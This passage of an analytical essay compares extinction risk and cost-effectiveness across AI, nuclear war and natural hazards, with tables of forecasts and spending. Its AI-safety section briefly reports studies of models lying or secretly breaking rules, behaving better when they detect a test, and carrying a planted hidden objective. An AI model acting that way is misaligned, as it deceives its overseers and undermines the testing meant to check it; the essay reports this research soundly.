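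Preparing for nuclear winter could also make nuclear war seem less terrible, and a rival might see the preparations as a sign that a government was getting ready to fight. Supporters of resilient foods have tried to estimate the effect of complacency from what happened when scientists discovered nuclear winter in the 1980s. The expected death toll from a nuclear war rose about tenfold, and arsenals fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which might have reduced the damage from a war by 10%. They infer that complacency would cancel only about 1% of the benefit of a food plan. This estimate is unreliable because it depends on one episode, in which arsenals also fell for many other reasons. Still, a leader deciding whether to launch is unlikely to be thinking about seaweed farms in neutral countries, and the Centre expects neither problem to arise if governments present the plans as general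 protection against crop failure.

Shared measures make it harder to say which cause a donor is supporting. People would use a food plan mostly in years of volcanic cooling, because the Centre expects volcanoes to cause most cooling disasters. But most of the extinction risk the plan addresses comes from nuclear war, which Grilo's calculation from soot and famine puts at about 16,000 times his estimate for supervolcanoes. A foundation restricted to natural hazards and one restricted to nuclear war could both fund the plan within their rules, without first settling which risk is larger.

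## What can be done about AI risk, and how much is spent on it

A hotline or a food plan interrupts a chain of events that scientists can describe in some detail. AI safety researchers are trying to interrupt one whose last steps involve systems that nobody has built. They can measure whether a method makes today's models more honest or easier to control, but not how much it lowers the chance of extinction.

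### Training systems to have the intended goals

If developers could reliably give an AI the goals they intend, a more capable system would be less likely to turn against people. One approach is to teach a model explicit rules and train it to reason about them before it acts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported trying this on OpenAI's o3 model. The model took covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% after it.

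But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that models behave better when they do, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute still saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

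AI may speed up the search for better safety methods. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic gave to nine Claude agents. In a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents closed 97% of the measured performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Agents can work this cheaply when they can check their progress against a score, but nobody has a score for whether a future system will stay loyal once it no longer needs people.

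Anthropic is also unsure whether alignment would hold if AI designed its own successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company calling this "something we are least certain about", partly because rare faults could compound.

### Reading a system's internal workings

A model can pass tests while having an unintended goal, so interpretability researchers search the billions of numbers that produce its answers for signs of such a goal. If they found a dangerous one, the developer could retrain the model or withhold it.

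In a March 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams also learned a lot from the training data, so inspecting the model's internals explains only part of their success.

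The methods still explain only a small part of what a model does. Also in March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the steps a Claude model took to reach its answers, and got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can find a bad goal with a partial explanation, but they can't rule one out.

### Testing before release

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Testing lowers risk only if somebody acts on the results, for example by delaying a release or adding safeguards. Some evaluators work outside the AI companies. Britain's institute, for instance, tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

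Outsiders have also begun to examine how companies build their models. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

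But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That would help evaluators reach better conclusions, but the public would still have to take those conclusions on trust if Anthropic kept the right to redact.

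### Laws and agreements

Governments can slow AI development to give safety researchers more time, or let companies release a system only if they have evidence that it is safe. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But developers don't need the state's approval to release a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

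A pause would be much harder to arrange. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports Anthropic's view that leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and have a way to check on one another, as the nuclear powers did under Cold War treaties. Anthropic thinks that if one company stopped alone, it would mostly lose its lead.

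Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, hopes for a G20 deal on AI in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Countries would find it much easier to agree on that principle than on how to inspect each other's data centres.

### What a dollar achieves

Nobody has a credible figure for the share of AI extinction risk that a dollar removes. Medical researchers can give a treatment to some patients and not to others, but as NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, nobody can run the world several times with different safety programmes and count the extinctions. Researchers can run trials on smaller outcomes, such as whether a fellowship produces good researchers, but they then have to guess how much those outcomes matter.

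Several people have made rough estimates anyway, usually as the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Effect and cost of the whole AI safety community, by NunoSempere | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| A guess that grants from a mostly AI-focused fund do 10–100 times as much good as global health grants | $34 million to $340 million |
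| Gut feeling about available grants, by the forum writer Linch | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities | $133 million to $333 million |

The estimate based on global health restates the original guess in different units. Rethink Priorities uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate how to compare causes. It assumes that $8–20 billion would reduce existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points. NunoSempere converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point, which is about 80 times too low.

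NunoSempere's own estimate is the most explicit. It is based on four assumptions: the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, it has 300 to 10,000 members, each member costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and members have worked for three to seven years on average. The top of the resulting range is about 700 times the bottom. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that all four assumptions might be inaccurate.

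The average cost depends on how it is calculated. The median in NunoSempere's simulations is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion because the community achieves almost nothing in a few simulations. For a donor who wants to know the average risk removed per dollar, averaging that quantity directly gives one basis point for about $7.4 million.

None of these estimates can be used in Grilo's comparison without adjustment. His estimate of AI extinction risk, 1 in 100,000 a year, comes to about 10 basis points over a century. NunoSempere's upper assumption is that the community has already removed 200 basis points. Removing one basis point would eliminate a tenth of the risk on Grilo's estimate, but only a thousandth on Ord's. Someone who adopts Grilo's low estimate must therefore also expect each dollar to remove fewer basis points.

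Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, avoids this problem by modelling how much of the risk extra safety work would remove. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its systems more capable. Moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case, reductions of about a third and 44%. But Gan has to assume how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which is what a donor needs to know, and measures what the company gives up in lost services to customers rather than dollars.

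Economists can more easily estimate how much reducing the risk would be worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, even without counting future generations. This is a good argument for paying for effective protection, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to provide it.

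### How much is spent

Grilo puts spending on AI safety research in 2023 at $114 million, of which about $80 million came from grantmakers and the US National Science Foundation, $32 million from companies and $2 million from individual donors. Spending has grown a lot since then, though the newer figures cover different kinds of work.

The main sources on philanthropy are Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists 11 funders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives a figure for one company, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a figure for one government.

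| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| All 11 philanthropic funders | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion expected | AI safety grants, some counted twice |
| Anthropic | – | 6% of research computing in one week of July | Safety work, by the company's own estimate |
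| British government | – | £120 million ($161 million) extra for the AI Security Institute | Testing, research and technical standards |

The $1.8 billion probably overstates what charities and researchers will spend on extinction risk in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that $250 million of it will come from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Many of the grants also cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving committed $68 million to the research group Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million to the safety lab Redwood Research over two.

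Company spending could easily make up for that. If a company spent, say, $10 billion a year on computing for research, 6% would be $600 million, more than all 11 philanthropic funders gave in 2025. But companies can count as safety any work that mainly makes their products more reliable. The British figure is also hard to interpret because the Treasury gave no period for the extra £120 million. The Treasury also announced £165 million for biosecurity, which could reduce the risk from one of the ways AI might cause extinction without changing AI itself.

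These totals leave out most political spending, which is growing too. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that donors who want stricter AI regulation are paying to influence American elections.

At $1.8 billion a year, AI safety spending would be about 16 times Grilo's 2023 figure of $114 million. His $4.04 billion for nuclear risk would then be about twice as large as AI safety spending, rather than 35 times. If returns diminish logarithmically and the available projects are otherwise the same, the next dollar achieves about a sixteenth of what it did in 2023. Better projects may have appeared since then, but still using the $114 million figure makes AI look far more neglected than it is.

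### Competition, side effects and time

A company in a race has a reason to skip any safety measure that slows it down. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing supports their concern. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improving AI.

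Competition is a strong reason to doubt projects that depend on companies volunteering to slow down. It matters less for safety methods that also improve the product, since customers want an AI that does what they ask.

But those methods can speed up the race. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it became a standard way to make chatbots useful. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, mainstream machine learning absorbed the technique. NunoSempere adds that people from the AI safety community were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators. If safety work brings dangerous systems sooner, funding it could do harm. Donors can avoid some of that danger by choosing projects carefully. NunoSempere thinks interpretability research has little potential for harm, but warns that even if donors choose it, attention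 to safety could still alert others to how powerful AI could become.

Safety research may also finish too late to help, as a five-year project would if the decisive AI systems arrived in three years. Still, a 50% chance of finishing too late only halves a project's expected value, a small change compared with the 700-fold range in NunoSempere's estimate. A short deadline also makes early funding more valuable. Coefficient Giving argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It says its main constraint is staff time, which suggests that money alone can't expand the field much faster.

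The best reason for optimism is that the field is young. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, so many promising ideas are probably still untried. Researchers can also now test their ideas on real systems. Theory and strategy fell from 67% of the field's notable events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, by the count in *A genealogy of AI safety*. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, though it funds the field and so is inclined to think well of it.

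It also helps that a few companies build the most capable systems. If researchers persuade one of them to adopt a better training method, the change can reach millions of users without a treaty or a new law. This advantage would shrink if less careful companies caught up.

Many of the rules are still unwritten, so a campaign for or against regulation now might influence them for years. Leading the Future, a political fund that works to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of election funding. These groups may help elect politicians who want stronger laws, but those politicians will still have to decide what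 evidence of safety a company must provide, and researchers can't yet tell them what would be enough.

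## The two comparisons under different estimates

Grilo's claim depends on whether the gap between AI and nuclear war is wider than the gap between nuclear war and natural events. The wider the gap, the better a project on the lower-ranked risk has to be to make up for it. His figures for the two gaps, 59.8 million and 884, measure different things. A fair test first compares the sizes of the risks alone, then adjusts both gaps for tractability or spending in the same way.

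### How far apart the risks are

The natural risks in this table leave out pandemics.

| Estimates | AI ÷ nuclear | Nuclear ÷ natural | Nuclear estimate that would make the gaps equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo, asteroids and comets only | 1.69 million | 270 | 79 times higher |
| Ord, existential risk over a century | 100 | 10 | 3.2 times higher |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 5 | 17 | 1.8 times lower |

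On Grilo's and Ord's figures, the gap between AI and nuclear war is wider than the gap between nuclear war and natural risks, so the case for ranking nuclear war above AI is weaker, as Grilo says. On the superforecasters' figures, the case for ranking natural risks above nuclear war is weaker.

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on these ratios, though not on the absolute size of the risks. For nuclear war and natural events, Ord's ratio is 10 and the superforecasters' is 17, which agree to the nearest power of ten. For AI and nuclear war, Ord's ratio is 100 and the superforecasters' is about 5, which don't agree even that loosely. Most of the disagreement is about AI, where Ord's estimate is 26 times the superforecasters'. His nuclear estimate is only 1.4 times theirs, and his natural estimate is 2.3 times theirs.

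The last column of the table comes from dividing one gap by the other:

*(AI ÷ nuclear) ÷ (nuclear ÷ natural) = AI × natural ÷ nuclear²*

Grilo's ordering holds when the result is above 1. Because the formula squares nuclear risk, a tenfold error in the nuclear estimate changes the result a hundredfold, while a tenfold error in either of the other two estimates changes it tenfold. Grilo's margin of 79 leaves out spending and tractability, so it is smaller than the 260 that applied to his original figures.

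None of the three margins is wide enough to make its ordering secure. Using Oman's guesses about famine and leaving out the record of past wars reverses Grilo's ordering, because AI risk is then only 180 to 1,800 times nuclear risk, while nuclear risk is 250,000 to 2.5 million times comet risk. Ord's margin of 3.2 is about the size of the error he considers easily possible in any of his estimates.

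The superforecasters' margin is the smallest, and there is some evidence that their nuclear figures were too high. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 1%, which at a constant rate is about 1.3% by 2050. Yet the 2022 superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance by 2050 to a nuclear catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, about 80 times as many people. The worse outcome can't be more likely, so either the 2022 estimate was too high or the 2024 estimate was too low. If the 2022 group also overestimated the risk of nuclear extinction by a factor of more than 1.8, its corrected figures would support Grilo's ordering too.

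A higher AI estimate would have the same effect. The gaps become equal if the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 1.3% instead of 0.38%. The tournament's AI experts estimated 3%.

Grilo's AI figure also varies. In other comments he has put the risk of human extinction from all causes over the next ten years at about 1 in a million, or even 1 in 10 million. If AI accounted for all of it, AI risk would be about 17,000 or 1,700 times nuclear risk, well below 1.69 million. Both ratios are still larger than 270, but with the ratio of 1,700, a nuclear estimate 2.5 times higher would make the two gaps equal. Using the arithmetic mean of his two nuclear estimates instead of the geometric mean raises the nuclear figure 47-fold.

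### Time horizon and outcome

The superforecasters' ratios also depend on the date and on whether the question is about extinction or a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

| Superforecasters' 2022 forecasts | AI ÷ nuclear | Nuclear ÷ natural |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 3 | 7 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 5 | 17 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.02 | 190 |
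| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.5 | 80 |

They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. They also thought it was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by every date, and still nearly twice as likely by 2100. Someone who accepted these forecasts and wanted to prevent mass death could put nuclear war before AI without a special argument, but would need a very good one to put asteroids before nuclear war.

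The extinction ratios grow with time because the superforecasters expected natural risk to stay constant and nuclear and AI risk to rise. Their natural figures are about 0.5 in a million a year at all three dates. Their nuclear figures average 1.25 in a million a year to 2030 but 9.5 in a million a year to 2100. Yet those who predicted arsenal sizes expected only about 6% more warheads in 2040 than in 2022. The superforecasters may have expected war to become more likely or harder to survive, or they may just have found it difficult to scale very small probabilities to different periods.

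All these forecasts date from before 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that AI would kill at least 95% of humanity by 2100 rose from 26 times the nuclear figure in June 2022 to 57 times in September 2023, while the nuclear figure stayed the same.

The 2026 panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a newer estimate for catastrophe, attributing two-thirds of the risk to AI if progress is rapid. AI's share is then at least twice that of nuclear war. If progress is slow, nuclear war could still be the greater danger.

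Some of the change since 2022 comes from asking different people. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and nuclear experts gave nuclear war an 8% chance. The experts' estimates therefore already put the risk from AI at 1.5 times the risk from nuclear war, but the superforecasters, who judged both risks, rated AI's as the lower of the two.

Individual estimates vary far more than the medians. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. That is at least 1% a year, or about 1,000 times Grilo's AI figure. Excluding the few who answered zero, one in twenty participants in the 2022 tournament put AI extinction risk by 2100 below about 1 in a million, and one in twenty put it above 37%.

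*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complains that even combined forecasts disagree by more than a factor of ten. One Metaculus question gave a 0.3% chance of extinction before 2100, while a set of related questions implied at least a 3.66% chance of losing more than 95% of humanity. These outcomes aren't identical, but it is hard to believe their probabilities differ that much. The author prefers personal estimates of 50% for AI and 0.3% for nuclear war, a ratio of 167, but calls them "poorly-thought-out, weakly-endorsed".

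### What each project would have to achieve

Adding tractability to the comparison requires a nuclear project as a benchmark. After Grilo's discount, the lobbying campaign that Tan assessed removes 9 × 10^-12 of nuclear risk per dollar, or 0.9% per billion dollars. The billion is only a unit, since the whole campaign would cost $17.6 million.

An AI project is as good as this if it removes the same absolute amount of risk for the same money. Since AI risk is larger, the project can remove a smaller share of it. A natural-risk project has to remove a larger share. On Ord's figures:

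*AI: 0.9% ÷ 100 = 0.009%*

*Natural: 0.9% × 10 = 9%*

On the superforecasters' figures to 2100:

*AI: 0.9% ÷ 5.1 = 0.18%*

*Natural: 0.9% × 17.2 = 15%*

The survey by Williams and colleagues gives a second estimate of how much nuclear work can reduce risk. Its most popular policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of establishing it from 15% to 25%. The money would therefore remove about 2.5% of the risk in expectation (10 percentage points × 25%), or 5% per billion dollars if another $500 million achieved as much. The superforecasters' answers imply 2.4% per billion.

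The other favourite was for each nuclear-armed state to review how its weapons might be used by accident. For this, the experts' answers imply 6% per billion and the superforecasters' 0.6%. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians, and the survey asked about wars that kill at least 10 million people, not extinction. Still, Grilo's 0.9% falls within the range, near the bottom.

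| Size estimates | Nuclear risk removed per $1 billion | AI risk that AI work must remove | Natural risk that natural-risk work must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.9% | 0.009% | 9% |
| Ord | 5% | 0.05% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 0.9% | 0.18% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 5% | 1% | 86% |
| Grilo | 0.9% | 0.0000005% | 243% |
| Grilo | 5% | 0.000003% | 1,350% |

No project can remove more than 100% of a risk, so on Grilo's figures a billion dollars of work on asteroids and comets could never match a billion dollars of nuclear work at these rates. A smaller project could, but to match the $17.6 million campaign at the same cost, it would have to remove 4.3% of the risk from asteroids and comets. Salotti's shelters remove far less, about 0.27% per billion dollars.

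AI work meets the requirement on Ord's figures. Linch guesses that removing one basis point of existential risk costs $100 million to $1 billion. At that price, a billion dollars would remove between 0.1% and 1% of the AI risk Ord estimates. Even the low end is 11 times what AI work needs to match the lobbying campaign and twice what it needs to match the communications network.

The choice is much closer under the superforecasters' figures. Linch's estimates assume a large AI risk, so it is safer to keep the share of AI risk removed, 0.1% to 1%, than the number of basis points. AI work would then have to remove 0.18% of AI risk to match the lobbying and about 1% to match the network. A donor who accepts the superforecasters' risks and the nuclear experts' view of the network could reasonably fund the network first.

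Natural-risk work has a harder task on either set of figures. If most natural risk comes from volcanoes, as Ord thinks, better sky surveys can't remove 9% of it. Food planning might remove that much, but it also counts as nuclear work.

### Risk per dollar already spent

Grilo gets 59.8 million by comparing how much risk remains for each dollar the world already spends on AI and on nuclear war. He does not make that calculation for natural risks.

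Nuclear spending here is his $4.04 billion a year, and AI spending is the $1.8 billion that philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. For asteroids and comets, the $320 million that Congress gave NEO Surveyor and OSIRIS-APEX for 2026 is a minimum, since it covers only two missions. The volcano figure is the weakest because it is several years old. Gulf News' *A giant volcano could end human life on Earth* put American spending on volcano hazards at about $22 million a year.

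With Grilo's risk estimates, the yearly extinction risk per dollar is:

*Nuclear war: 5.93 × 10^-12 ÷ $4.04 billion = 1.47 × 10^-21*

*Asteroids and comets: 2.20 × 10^-14 ÷ $320 million = 6.9 × 10^-23*

*Supervolcanoes: 3.38 × 10^-14 ÷ $22 million = 1.54 × 10^-21*

The estimated risk from nuclear war is 21 times that from asteroids and comets, but the risk from supervolcanoes is about 5% higher than that from nuclear war, which is effectively a tie. The next table repeats the calculation with the other estimates. The superforecasters didn't separate volcanoes from impacts.

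| Size estimates | AI ÷ nuclear | Nuclear ÷ impacts | Nuclear ÷ supervolcanoes | Nuclear ÷ both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | 3.8 million | 21 | 0.96 | 9 |
| Ord | 220 | 79 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Superforecasters | 12 | – | – | 1.5 |

Grilo's ordering now holds on all three sets of estimates. The superforecasters' figures no longer reverse it, because the world spends about 12 times as much on nuclear risk as on these natural risks, but only about twice as much on nuclear risk as philanthropists spend on AI safety. Counting what AI companies spend would narrow AI's lead, but the reversal would return only if total AI safety spending exceeded $14 billion a year.

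On Ord's figures, work on supervolcanoes looks 18 times as attractive as work on nuclear war. Work on asteroids and supervolcanoes combined looks much less attractive than work on supervolcanoes alone, because most of the combined spending goes to asteroids, which pose the smaller share of the risk.

Nuclear war and supervolcanoes tie on Grilo's figures, but either could rank higher depending on which spending counts. If the world spends more than $23 million a year on volcanoes, which is likely once other countries' observatories are included, nuclear war ranks higher. But most of that money protects nearby towns and aircraft. If only $1 million a year went to the global effects of supervolcanoes, they would lead nuclear war by a factor of 23. Similarly, Grilo's impact risk comes entirely from comets, but nearly all of the $320 million goes to asteroids. If comets also received only $1 million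 a year, they would lead nuclear war by a factor of 15.

An analyst who counts spending that narrowly for natural risks should do the same for nuclear war. Philanthropists give about $30 million a year to reducing nuclear risk. If only that money is counted, the extinction risk per dollar from nuclear war is about 6 times that from supervolcanoes and 9 times that from comets, even if each of those gets only $1 million.

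Risk per dollar spent is a good guide to where the next dollar should go only if doubling each budget would remove a similar share of each risk. That is most doubtful for volcanoes, since nobody knows how to stop a large eruption. On Ord's figures, the factor of 18 disappears if doubling the volcano budget removes less than an eighteenth of the share of risk that doubling the nuclear budget does, which could easily be the case if the extra money buys more seismometers.

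### Which inputs matter

The estimate of nuclear extinction risk matters most, because both comparisons include it. Both also include nuclear tractability. Replacing the 0.9% for lobbying with the 5% for the communications network narrows AI's lead over nuclear war by a factor of 5.6 and widens nuclear war's lead over natural risk by the same factor. The ratio between the two leads therefore changes about 31-fold.

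New conflicts could also change these ratios. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected fighting between Russia and NATO to make a nuclear catastrophe three times as likely. If extinction risk from nuclear war also tripled, Ord's ratios of 100 and 10 would become 33 and 30, which are almost equal. Grilo's would become about 560,000 and 810. His ordering would still hold, but his margin for error in the nuclear estimate would fall from 79-fold to about 26-fold. Experts gave such fighting a 5% chance. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance, and the median expert thought it would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

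The effect of the AI estimate on the comparison depends on the nuclear estimate. With Grilo's nuclear figure, the gap between AI and nuclear risk would still be wider than the gap between nuclear and natural risk even if AI risk were 1,000 times lower than he assumes. With the superforecasters' nuclear figure, raising AI risk from 0.38% to 1.3% is enough to change which gap is wider.

Several inputs that are hard to estimate have little effect on the comparisons. Using $150 million instead of $320 million for planetary defence cuts nuclear war's lead over impacts from a factor of 21 to 10. Adding natural pandemics lowers the nuclear-to-natural ratio from 10 to 5 on Ord's figures and from 17 to 12 on the superforecasters', but doesn't change which gap is wider on either. Allowing for the growth in AI safety spending since 2023 makes no practical difference on Grilo's figures, where AI still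 leads nuclear war by a factor of 3.8 million. But on the superforecasters' figures it cuts AI's lead from a factor of about 180 to 12, which an unusually good nuclear project could overcome.
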